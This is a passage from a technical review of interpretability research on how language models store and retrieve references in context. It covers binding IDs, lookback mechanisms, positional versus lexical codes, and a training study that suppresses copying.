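| None | 99 | 100 |
| On the countries | 0 | 3 |
| On the names | 0 | 1 |
| On both | 97 | 99 |

Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The score compares only the two countries in the prompt, corrected for any general preference between them. A score near zero therefore means the model favoured the other country, though not necessarily over every other word.

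Swapping both sets of tags changes more activations than swapping one, yet it restores the right answers. The answers depend on whether the tags match, as we would expect if the tags work as references.

The tags also carry over between tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, erasing the tags reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent). Putting back tags estimated from the same task raised it to 88 per cent. Tags from a task about fruits raised it to 80 per cent and those from a task about coloured shapes to 71 per cent, but those from a task based on biographies raised it to only 47 per cent. A code for "second pair" therefore seems partly independent of what the pairs are.

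Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and their interventions worked better in larger models. They also found a question-answering task for which the model uses a different method. They tested what the model stores while it reads the text, and only speculate that attention heads compare the binding IDs when the model is asked a question.

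### The lookback mechanism

Prakash and colleagues traced references from where the model creates them to where it retrieves the answer. Their prompts are short stories about two people who each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one person believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person couldn't know. If the question is about Carla and the cup, the answer is "coffee".

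The main experiments use Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. It seems to answer with two lookbacks in a row.

| Layers | Token | What its activation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | The people and containers in the story | Codes for their order: Carla is the second person and the cup the second container |
| 33–38 | "coffee" | Copies of Carla's and the cup's codes (the address), and a code for "second drink" (the payload) |
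| By 34 | The last token | Further copies of Carla's and the cup's codes (the pointer) |
| 34–52 | The last token | The code for "second drink" |
| After 56 | The last token | "coffee" |

In the binding lookback, the pointer at the last token matches the address at "coffee", and attention fetches the code for "second drink". This payload is a reference that serves as the pointer in the answer lookback, where it matches the same code at "coffee" and attention fetches the word. The model creates both copies of the code, whereas an induction circuit relies on a word that occurs twice in the text.

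Prakash and colleagues suggest why a model would learn to do this. While processing the story, the model has no access to later tokens, so it can't work out the answer to a question that comes afterwards. But it can label the drinks in a way that will help with many possible questions.

To test the answer lookback, the researchers wrote a second story in which Carla and the cup come first and both drinks are new. The question is still about Carla and the cup, but the answer is now "tea". They transplanted the last token's activation from this story into the original one. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". At those layers the activation carried a code for "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. After layer 56 the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation holds the drink itself.

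With only two drinks, "beer" might just mean that the transplant destroyed the old reference and the model fell back on the other drink. However, the model consistently switched to "beer", whereas a model that had lost its reference would probably sometimes answer "coffee" or "unknown". The researchers also found the same mechanism in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, in stories with three people, three containers and three drinks. A remaining limitation is that both stories come with the same question, so moving the question would leave "coffee" in place and look like no effect.

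Another experiment separates the code stored with a drink from the drink itself. The researchers changed only the order of the two sentences, so "beer" came second. They then replaced the activation at "beer" in the original story with the activation at "beer" in the reordered one, and did the same for "coffee". Each new activation came from the same word in the other position. At layers 33 to 38, this replacement made the model give the wrong drink.

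They also changed the codes at their source, the names and containers in the story. When they held the activations at the drinks fixed, the answer switched to the other drink. When they let those activations update, the answer generally did not switch, because the address and the pointer both changed and still matched. Feng and Steinhardt's double swap follows the same logic, except that here the model makes the second change itself.

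The clearest sign of two separate copies comes from stories that state who can see whom. If Bob can't see Carla, the right answer about what Bob believes is in the cup is "unknown", but if he can, it is "coffee". The researchers transplanted activations from a story in which one person can see the other into a story in which that person can't:

| Where they transplanted activations | Layers at which the answer changed |
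|---|---|
| The sentences about who can see whom | 10–23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
| Both | From 10 onwards |

Between layers 24 and 31, the two transplants work only when done together. This makes sense if the model has already made an address and a pointer but hasn't yet used them. Replacing just one leaves them mismatched, so the lookup fails. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what this lookback retrieves, though they suspect it is the ordering code of the person who can be seen.

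A whole activation contains far more than a reference, so they also looked for the part that matters. They learned a projection $W$ onto a small number of directions and replaced only that part of the original activation $h_o$ with the corresponding part of the other story's activation $h_c$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = W h_c + (I - W)\, h_o.$$

For the answer lookback, the change from "coffee" to "beer" or "tea" was as consistent as when they replaced the whole activation. They trained the projection to produce the expected answer, so it could have found directions that the model doesn't normally use. But the projection also worked on examples not used to train it, and the full transplants had already shown that the activation contained the reference.

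Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results, although the researchers didn't look for small subspaces in those models. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, they also found ordering codes and the answer lookback in an existing set of more varied stories. The pointer was at almost the same layers, 33 to 51, but in a significantly different subspace. A code for "second" may therefore not have the same direction in every kind of text.

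*Labelling, Variables, and In-Context Learning in Llama2*, an informal post on the forum LessWrong, reports something similar in a toy example. When the prompt gives an object a label, such as "Bob" for a red square, Llama 2 passes the association along "by reference not by value". The reference is to a place such as "the third item in the list" rather than to a token's position. The author describes the post as their first work in the field, so it only modestly supports the larger studies.

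### References to parts of an image

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, used a more discriminating version of the test on Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Its language part has 36 layers. Each image is a strip of four panels, each showing a shape with a letter inside, and the model has to give the letter inside a named shape. The table shows a pair of prompts that follow their design, with letters chosen for this example.

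| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Shape asked for | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | star, B | heart, G | circle, M | square, W | star | B |
| Donor | square, C | circle, F | heart, H | star, N | heart | H |

A transplant from the donor can have five outcomes. An answer of B means the transplant had no effect, and H means it copied the donor's answer. The donor's answer was in panel 3, so M means the transplant moved a reference to that panel. If it moved the donor's question, the model looks for the heart in the original image and answers G. If it moved the donor's layout, the model looks for the star in panel 4, where the donor has it, and answers W. The example with the boxes couldn't separate the last two outcomes, since both would have given "key".

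The researchers first transplanted the whole activation at the last token, a colon. Up to layer 20, the answer stayed the same in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. At layers 23 to 29, the transplant moved the reference, most reliably at layer 24 (78.6 per cent of cases). From layer 30 onwards, it copied the donor's letter in at least 95 per cent of cases. It moved the question or the layout in at most 6.2 per cent of cases at any layer. The last token therefore holds a reference to a panel before it holds the letter, much as the last token in the Llama model holds "second drink" before "coffee".

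To find out where the reference comes from, they transplanted parts of individual attention heads. They ranked all 1,152 heads on one set of prompts, chose how many to use on another, and tested that selection on 500 more pairs. The answers in the table refer to the example above.

| What they transplanted | Expected answer | Cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of 16 "binding heads" at the shape word | M (reference) | 85.9 |
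| Queries of 8 heads at the shape word | G (question) | 81.0 |
| Image keys that 8 heads read at the shape word | W (layout) | 83.1 |
| Both these queries and these keys | M (reference) | 95.0 |
| Image values that the binding heads read | B (no change) | 95.4 |
| Values that 16 "relay heads" read at the last token | M (reference) | 87.5 |
| Queries of 32 "gaze heads" at the last token | M (reference) | 74.0 |
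| Image values that the gaze heads read | C (the donor's letter in panel 1) | 93.7 |

Transplanting activations from the same number of randomly chosen heads, in the same layers as the binding heads, moved the reference in at most 0.1 per cent of cases.

These results show that the model computes the reference by matching queries to keys. At the word "star", the queries encode which shape to look for, and the keys encode which shape is in each panel. Transplanting only the queries or only the keys makes the model match one prompt's question to the other prompt's layout. Changing the image values that the binding heads read doesn't affect the answer, so these heads must pass on the star's location rather than the letter inside it.

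The relay heads then carry the reference from the shape word to the last token. To check this, Gandikota and colleagues changed the binding heads' outputs but gave the relay heads the original values. The original answer returned in 99.8 per cent of cases. In the reverse experiment, only the relay heads received the changed activation, and the reference still moved in 89.0 per cent of cases. Finally, the gaze heads use the reference to form their queries, attend to the right panel and bring back its letter.

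The binding heads also work when the question names something other than a shape. In prompts that asked for the letter inside a circle of a certain colour, transplanting the outputs of the same 16 heads moved the reference in 96.9 per cent of cases. The heads are pointer-like in the loose sense because they perform the same operation on different content, while their outputs, which vary from prompt to prompt, are pointers in the strict sense.

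Removing parts of this mechanism gave mixed results. When the researchers stopped the relay heads from attending to the text, the model kept its right answer in 7.8 per cent of cases, against 99.8 per cent when they did the same to random heads. But when they stopped the gaze heads from attending to the image, the model was still right in 88.2 per cent of cases, because information about the letter had also reached other tokens after the shape word. Blocking that route as well reduced the figure to 2.6 per cent. If the researchers had relied on removal alone, they might have concluded that the gaze heads hardly matter.

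The same method can reveal what kind of reference a model uses. When several panels contain the named shape, the model lists their letters from left to right and has to keep track of where it is. In one experiment, the model had already given the letters from panels 2 and 4 in the donor run. The original prompt asked for the letters inside hearts, which were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the model had not yet answered. The researchers transplanted the activation from the donor's last comma to the point where the original answer would start. If the activation carried a count of two answers, the model should skip two hearts and give the letter in panel 3. If it carried the set of finished panels, the model should give the letter in panel 1, and if it carried "done up to panel 4", the letter in panel 6.

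At layers 13 to 18, the model gave the letter in panel 3 in 78 to 91 per cent of cases, but at layer 20 it gave the letter in panel 6 in 98.4 per cent. The comma therefore seems to hold a count at the earlier layers and a place in the image by layer 20. When the next matching panel contained the letter the model had just written, the model usually wrote it again, as expected if it tracks panels rather than letters.

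### When attention maps don't show the lookup

In these experiments, the researchers infer a lookup from how the answer changes. Checking where the attention heads attend would be more direct, but it can fail even in a very simple model. *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, an undated blog post, describes a small transformer that is given an address and a memory of bits and must output the bit at that address. When the author flipped the addressed bit, the output flipped too about 99.5 per cent of the time, while flipping any other bit changed the output about 0.5 per cent of the time.

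With a small memory, the attention maps clearly showed the lookup, with one layer collecting the address and the next attending to the right cell. With a larger memory, the final query barely favoured the right cell for most addresses, though the answers were still correct. An attention map shows how much weight a position gets, but not what its value contains. A head can attend strongly to a cell whose value contributes almost nothing, or bring useful information from a cell with little weight. The lookup can also be spread over many heads and layers.

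A patching experiment compared a normal run with one in which the addressed bit was flipped, then restored the normal activations one position and one layer at a time. This showed the bit's value moving from its cell towards the output. Because both runs used the same address, the experiment could trace only the payload. Locating the reference would require two runs with different addresses.

### From references to SAE features

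None of these studies locates a reference in a single SAE feature. Feng and Steinhardt find references in vectors they add to activations, Prakash and colleagues in whole activations and low-rank subspaces, and Gandikota and colleagues in whole activations and the outputs of sets of heads. A reference could be a sum of several features, or an SAE might reconstruct it poorly.

Hoang and colleagues, by contrast, study individual features but don't test whether these carry a reference. They also look only at the last token, at a point 46 per cent of the way through Gemma-2-2B. In the Llama model, the last token holds the code for the drink from about 43 to 65 per cent of the way through. In the vision-language model, it holds the reference from about 64 to 81 per cent, and transplanting that token's activation has almost no effect in the first half of the model.

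These proportions are only a rough guide, since the models and tasks differ. But the rule-completion and translation prompts also end with a colon, a few tokens after the word that determines the answer, such as "storpist" or "apple". If Gemma-2-2B works like the vision-language model, the reference may still be at that word's position at layer 12, which the researchers didn't check. The copying task is different, because its last token is the word to match.

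Researchers could connect the two kinds of study by removing the pointer-like features while the model performs a lookback. As with copying, we would learn more from the type of mistake than from the fall in accuracy. If the model named the wrong drink from the story, that would suggest it had lost the reference but was still attempting the lookup.

Transplanting features would be more direct. For a set $S$ of features, researchers could change only their strengths to those in the donor prompt:

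$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S} \big(z_j^{\text{donor}} - z_j\big)\, d_j.$$

If this changed "coin" to "ring" in the example with the boxes, it would show that these features carry enough of the reference to redirect the lookup. Features that are active on every prompt could redirect it only if their strengths varied with the item, and nobody has checked whether the strengths of the features Hoang and colleagues selected do.

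Researchers could also search for such features instead of testing a set chosen by activity. Prakash and colleagues learned which directions to transplant, and Hoang and colleagues took their country features from a method that learns which SAE features to transplant. Researchers could combine the two approaches by training a mask over SAE features so that transplanting the selected features makes the model output "ring". Training the mask for "shell" would instead favour features that carry the retrieved content. Gemma-2-2B would need easier stories than those of Prakash and colleagues, since even the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 answered only 45 per cent of their simpler questions correctly.

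If the search succeeded, researchers could use Kamath and colleagues' decomposition of attention scores to test whether the features help attention find the right item. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* offers an alternative that doesn't start from an SAE. It splits the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and finds parts related to binding in large language models. Researchers could then check whether any SAE features line up with those parts.

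The "context-binding" features, which Sun and colleagues liken to registers, would be worth including. Sun and colleagues suggest that these features may play a role similar to binding mechanisms, but say their results don't prove it. Three of the eleven feature pairs with the strongest steering results are at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer Hoang and colleagues study. If transplanting the strengths of such a pair made the model fetch a different item from the same text, the pair would be carrying a reference and not just the current topic.

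## What a stored reference specifies: position, name or the item itself

In the stories about beliefs and the images with panels, the transplanted reference specified a position, such as the second drink or the third panel. A reference could also specify a name or the item itself. Suppose a prompt lists what four people love, ending with "Tim loves tea", and then asks what Tim loves. The model could look for the fourth pair, for the item paired with "Tim", or for "tea" itself, if an earlier step has already identified "tea" as the item to fetch. *Mixing Mechanisms* calls these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and finds that language models use all three together.

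### One transplant, three answers

To tell the mechanisms apart, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer:

| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair | Fourth pair | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | Tim | tea |
| Donor | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | Ann | pie |

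They then transplant the last token's activation from the donor prompt into the original one. The new answer shows what the activation specified.

| What the activation specifies | What the model looks for in the original list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A position | The second pair | jam |
| A name | The pair with Ann in it | ale |
| The item itself | "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that affects the answer | Tim's pair, as before | tea |

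A reflexive reference is useful, even though it specifies the very item to be retrieved, because a transformer can only use earlier tokens when it processes each token. In "Tim loves tea", the model processes "Tim" before "tea", so it can't label "Tim" with "tea" in preparation for a later question, "Who loves tea?". It can instead store a code at "tea" that points back to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies that code from the first "tea", passes it to the last token and uses it to find "Tim".

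An answer of "pie" could also mean that the transplant moved a finished answer. To test this, the researchers changed the donor's answer to "cod", which doesn't appear in the original list. The model would still output "cod" if the transplant carried a finished answer, but not if it carried a reference, because the list has no "cod" to retrieve. In the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, transplants at the last layer before retrieval didn't produce the missing item, but transplants one layer later did. The later transplants show that the model can output a word that isn't in its prompt, so the earlier activation must have held a reference.

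### How the mix changes along a list

The researchers tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran two tasks on all nine models and all ten tasks on two of them. In lists of 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost by itself when it specified the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers. Many other answers were items close to the specified position, so the positional code seems to blur there rather than disappear. The blur increases with the length of the list, which explains why earlier studies with two or three groups could account for their results by position alone.

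To compensate in the middle, the model relies mainly on the lexical mechanism if the answer comes last in its group, and mainly on the reflexive one if it comes first.

A blurred positional code could also help explain why the models Niu and colleagues tested did so badly in the middle of Word Index lists, where only position identifies the answer. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because those models already failed on four-word lists, where the code should still be fairly sharp.

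To test whether three mechanisms are enough, the researchers built a simple formula for the score of each item $i$ in the list:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the places the three references point to. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, so it also supports neighbouring items, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each support only one item. The researchers fitted the weights to transplant results from Gemma-2-2B and tested the formula on held-out combinations of places.

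The formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own probabilities, compared with 0.44 for a formula that puts all the probability on the item at $i_P$. The paper calls the 0.95 figure 95 per cent agreement, but it measures the similarity between two probability distributions, with 1 meaning identical, rather than the share of answers predicted correctly. Each of the model's distributions is an average over 150 transplants. Giving every item the same probability scores 0.50, and the gain over that baseline is still large. Removing terms lowers the score as expected. Without the lexical term, it falls to 0.75 when the answer comes last in its group, but only to 0.94 when it comes first. Without the reflexive term, it falls to 0.92 when the answer comes last and 0.69 when it comes first.

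### Several codes in one attention head

The codes don't need separate attention heads. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* looked for them in heads of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B that attend to the right box when a prompt lists nine objects and their boxes. To isolate the code for order, the researchers compared how queries and keys vary together when the places match and when they don't:

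$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{same place}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q k^{\top} \mid \text{different place}\big].$$

Anything that affects both averages equally cancels out, and the directions that remain carry the match in order. A similar comparison isolates the match in names. The code for order usually took up two or three dimensions of a head's space, and the code for names took up nine or ten. The researchers then swapped these codes between the correct box's key and another box's key. Swapping either code moved some of the attention to the other box, and swapping both moved most of it.

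Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, makes the stronger claim that models find a stated fact by its order of mention rather than by the name in the question. One test uses sentences like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", where Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In all three models tested, the activation after a question about someone like Carol resembled the average for "second fact" more than the average for "third name" in at least 96 per cent of cases. The models therefore seem to encode the position of the fact rather than that of the name.

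Zhou also averaged the change in the last token's activation when the question switched from one fact to another, then added this average to the last token's activation in questions about new lists of four facts. Qwen2.5-7B switched to the intended fact in 84 per cent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 54 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B in 36 per cent. Adding random vectors of the same length almost never caused the intended switch.

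This is good evidence for a positional code that carries over between texts, but weaker evidence against a lexical one. Averaging over many different names removes what is specific to each one, so the vector could hardly contain a lexical code. The name in the question also stays the same when Zhou adds the vector, so a lexical code would still lead the model to the original fact. This may be why the vector often fails in Gemma and Llama.

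Models may also use other arrangements. *Slot Machines* (2026) describes separate, largely orthogonal slots for the current entity and the previous one. The non-frontier models in that study did poorly on a task that seems to require several bindings on one token. Newer frontier models could do the task, so they may bind information in more sophisticated ways.

### The effect of positional encoding

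How much a model relies on position depends partly on its architecture. Attention compares the content of queries and keys, so most transformers need an extra signal for where each token is. The usual method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates every query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Some newer models vary the method between layers, for example by using RoPE only in layers that attend to a short window of recent text and no positional encoding in layers that attend to the whole context.

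Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, ran the transplant test on 22 models and calculated the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that use RoPE the same way throughout, and at most 0.53 in all nine hybrids. The gap between the groups is small and doesn't hold for every task. But the ratios range widely, from 0.28 in the smallest Gemma 4 model to 1.85 in the largest Qwen2.5 model. Of the three models that Zhou tested, Qwen2.5-7B has by far the highest ratio, 1.28, which fits its greater response to a purely positional vector.

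Models from different families also differ in their training, so Enouen and Galhotra examined three small models that other researchers had trained identically apart from these design choices. In two of them, every other layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens. The table gives percentages for the versions trained on texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

| Measure | RoPE, no windows | Windows, RoPE in all layers | Windows, RoPE only in window layers |
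|---|---|---|---|
| Positional answers after a transplant | 17.6 | 19.4 | 10.0 |
| Lexical answers after a transplant | 56.6 | 46.6 | 68.6 |
| Probe accuracy for place in the list | 94.8 | 91.6 | 82.7 |
| Probe accuracy for the paired object | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| Finding the values of several keys | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |
| Finding one key among similar ones | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |

The windows alone don't reduce the use of position, but removing RoPE from the other layers does. Removing it also makes an item's place in the list harder to read from the activations, but leaves information about the paired object intact. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that when a model encodes order less well, it learns to rely on content instead.

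They also use the shift to explain the last two rows. In the final task, each key is a string of four words, two of which are the same in every key. A model that relies on content should confuse such keys more often. In the versions trained on longer texts, wrong answers taken from a competing key made up about 15 per cent of all answers in the RoPE model, 22 per cent in the second model and 44 per cent in the third. This pattern fits the explanation, but the explanation is incomplete, because even a positional lookup has to compare the keys first to find the right one.

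### Longer inputs

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) asked whether positional or symbolic lookup works better on long inputs. They classify a head by how its attention changes when the tokens in a prompt are reordered. A positional head keeps attending to the same positions, while a symbolic head follows the tokens to their new positions.

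Researchers trained 12-layer transformers with one head per layer on two tasks. In the number task, a number specifies how many places to jump back. In the letter task, each item is a pair such as "GD", whose second letter points to an earlier pair that starts with D. Each problem takes one to four jumps. The models reached their best accuracy only once their heads had become clearly positional or symbolic. The number task required both kinds of head, while the letter task required only symbolic heads.

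The researchers also proved limits for a simple RoPE head that performs each lookup. What matters is the gap between the highest attention score and the second highest, because a head with a small gap can hardly tell the right token from its closest rival. For an input of $n$ tokens, a rotation angle of $\theta$ per token and an alphabet of $A$ letters, the gaps satisfy

$$\Delta_{\text{number}} \le \min\!\left(1-\cos\theta,\ \frac{2\pi^2}{n^2}\right), \qquad \Delta_{\text{letter}} \le 1-\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{A} - n\theta\right).$$

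With eight letters and the angles taken from the trained models, going from 20 to 100 tokens lowers the first limit from about 0.05 to 0.002, but the second only from 0.26 to 0.13. These limits apply to the constructed heads, but a real model can combine many heads and rotation angles.

The trained models behaved as predicted. On the letter task, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for inputs of up to 850 tokens, 53 times the training length, while the model for the number task mostly failed on inputs longer than those in training. Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-jump versions of both tasks to GPT 5.4, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 without letting them reason first. At a length of 100, all three scored below 10 per cent on the number task and above 65 per cent on the letter task.

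These results don't show that every positional code fails on long inputs, because counting tokens backwards is different from finding the second fact in a list. When *Mixing Mechanisms* added filler sentences between the groups in its lists, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became slightly more influential. The filler added distance but no new candidates, whereas Urrutia and colleagues added symbols that could compete with the right one. Which code is more robust may therefore depend on what makes the input longer.

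### When the facts change

In all these tests, the facts stay the same once the prompt has stated them. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes, then give instructions that put objects into boxes, remove them or move them. A model could update its record of every box after each instruction, or it could gather the information it needs only after the question appears.

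Their evidence favours waiting. Probes trained on the last token's activations in CodeLlama-13B predicted whether an object mentioned in the prompt was in the box in question with nearly 90 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50 per cent. Probes trained to predict which box each object was in were right less than 30 per cent of the time. The model also didn't seem to work through the instructions one by one across its layers, because the box's earlier contents were not easier to decode from earlier layers. Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but a second study reached a similar conclusion by intervening on the model.

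*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) uses prompts in which box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, and the two boxes then swap contents. The researchers found that the models leave the original pairs unchanged. When the question is about box R, the model redirects its reference to the position where box S first appeared and retrieves "sock" from there. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers transplanted the attention patterns of one group of heads from a prompt in which the answer was in the first position. This raised the logit of "rabbit", the object in that position in the original prompt, by 6.8. In a control where the two prompts differed only in their objects, the logit of the other prompt's object rose by only 0.3.

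The details vary between models. In Gemma 2 9B, shifting these heads' queries towards another binding ID redirected their attention, and shifting the keys as well largely cancelled the effect, as expected if queries and keys have to match. In two Llama models, shifting the queries had little effect, and most of the effect came from shifting the keys.

Removal works less well. If a prompt says to remove the jar from box 2, the model should stop listing the jar there. Tang and colleagues found that the model ranks "jar" lower as an answer even when the question is about a different box. They traced this to a "remove tag" at the object's token. Erasing the tag there brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box number did not. The model thus marks the jar as removed from every box. This causes no errors in the original test, because each object is in only one box.

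The researchers predicted that a global tag would cause mistakes in three situations and wrote 300 prompts for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt removes a hat from box 0, but the hat is in box 3 | 84 | 49 |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the prompt removes the one in box 0 | 56 | 27 |
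| The prompt removes a peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62 | 1 |

The first situation is the weakest test, because a reader might assume that the instruction named the wrong box by mistake. The second has only one sensible reading, yet both models still fail often. Erasing the tag at the best single layer corrected about three quarters of those failures in each model. The larger model almost never fails in the third situation, so a later instruction must be able to override the tag in that model.

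### Consequences for a single feature

Since several codes can lead to the same item, the model may still find it after losing one of them. A feature that carries one code should therefore matter on some prompts and not on others. The results of *Mixing Mechanisms* suggest where to look in a long list:

| Code the feature carries | Removal should do most harm | Removal should do little harm |
|---|---|---|
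| Positional | For the first and last groups | For groups in the middle |
| Lexical | In the middle, when the answer comes after the word in the question | When the answer comes before that word |
| Reflexive | In the middle, when the answer comes before the word in the question | When the answer comes after that word |

A feature that only triggers the lookup should be about equally important in all these cases. Nobody has tried this with the features that Hoang and colleagues selected. Their prompts wouldn't separate the codes well. In the copying, lookup and rule-completion tasks, the answer always comes after the words that identify it, so the model has little need for reflexive references.

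The layer Hoang and colleagues chose is another difficulty. They study the base version of Gemma-2-2B after layer 12. In the instruction-tuned version, the last token carries the references at layers 16 to 18. Blocking its attention to the relevant word in the question in layers 11 to 16 cut accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent, so it collects much of the necessary information in those layers. After layer 12 this transfer has probably only just begun, so in rule completion the features at the last token are more likely to help collect a reference than to contain one.

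## Training studies: whether copying and rule following arise together

The features that Hoang and colleagues selected for different tasks overlap, so copying and following a schema may depend on the same machinery. If they do, a model that never learned to copy well should also be bad at picking up a schema from examples. Fully trained models are poor evidence for this because most of them learned both. Several groups have therefore changed the training data, or tracked models through training to see which ability appears first.

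### A model with little reason to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 40 billion tokens. They trained one in the usual way. For the other, called Hapax after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once, they ignored the model's errors on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The loss is

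$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{j \in U} \log p(x_j \mid x_1, \dots, x_{j-1}),$$

where $U$ contains position $j$ only if the pair $(x_{j-1}, x_j)$ hasn't occurred earlier in the text. If a text mentions Aunt Sally twice, the second "Sally" doesn't count. The model still reads it, but gets no credit for predicting it. The rule excluded 31.7 per cent of all tokens.

When the models had to repeat a string of 25 random tokens, Hapax's accuracy was 66 per cent lower than the ordinary model's. Hapax also did worse on 23 of the 24 tasks where the answer was in the prompt and the two models differed significantly. When asked to choose the first of three listed words, Hapax scored 19.1 per cent and the ordinary model 94.9 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for picking from the list at random.

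By contrast, on tasks where the model has to supply the answer itself, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, Hapax was more accurate on 13 of the 21 tasks that showed a significant difference. The table gives some of the scores in per cent.

| Task | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer kept out of examples | Hapax, answer kept out of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 | 30.7 | 42.3 |
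| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Capitalising a word | 79.1 | 62.2 | 79.1 | 62.2 |
| Sentiment of a text | 64.1 | 15.8 | 2.8 | 35.4 |
| Person to instrument | 23.7 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 |

The last two columns come from a second test. Some tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples, where a model can copy it. When the researchers used only examples whose answers differed from the right one, Hapax was more accurate on 24 of 25 tasks.

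That figure makes Hapax look better than it is. Sentiment has only two labels, so if the right one is kept out, all five examples carry the wrong one. This will mislead a model that tends to copy labels, even if it can judge sentiment. Capital cities and past tenses are a fairer comparison because their answers rarely recur, and Hapax does better on both. In the second test, it does worse only on capitalising a word, where the answer is nearly a copy of the question.

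In the revised paper, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) report similar counts, 13 of 22 tasks and 26 of 28. They also report that both models learned to do such tasks at about the same point in training, and that the heads that produce function vectors still develop in Hapax and still matter for these tasks.

Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much a model's predictions improve between the 50th and the 500th token. Hapax gets worse on this measure during training. Sahin and colleagues found no significant difference between the models when they counted only tokens that copying couldn't predict, so the measure mostly reflects copying.

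### What Hapax may have kept

The training rule penalises copying as well as removing the reward for it. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later Aunt Mary. "Mary" counts towards the loss, and an induction head would have predicted "Sally". A token counts only if it has never followed the same token before, so any prediction an induction head makes for a counted token is wrong. The loss therefore favoured avoiding copies, which Hapax could learn to do by finding the earlier match and lowering the logit of the token that followed it.

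Hapax hardly copies, but some of the results suggest that part of the lookup may have survived, in which case schema following could still rely on it. Hapax became less likely to repeat natural text as training went on. Of the ten heads that attended most strongly to the token to be copied, six lowered its probability, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Ordinary induction heads didn't disappear either. The average attention of the top ten heads to the right token fell from 61 to 40 per cent, but one head still gave that token close to 100 per cent of its attention. Şahin and colleagues had earlier tried to stop these heads from forming directly. When they penalised the attention pattern, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. More induction heads formed than before when they reset the heads' weights during training.

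A stricter version of Hapax also ignored tokens that only resembled a repetition, 52.5 per cent of the total. Its accuracy on random strings was 89 per cent below the ordinary model's, and it did worse on most tasks that require a new answer. These weaker results on new answers could come from losing copying, but they could equally come from learning from less than half of the text. The stricter version still beat both other models on seven of eight tests of translating words into English.

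Translation is the only one of Hoang and colleagues' four tasks whose answer isn't in the prompt. Hapax is good evidence that a model can learn to translate from examples without learning to copy well. It is weaker evidence about an ordinary model, which may use the same parts for translating and copying because they are available. Copying and label lookup, the two tasks with the largest overlap under the TopK SAE, both require the model to retrieve a word from the prompt. Hapax was worse at nearly every task of that kind, so the experiment gives no reason to expect that these two tasks use separate parts.

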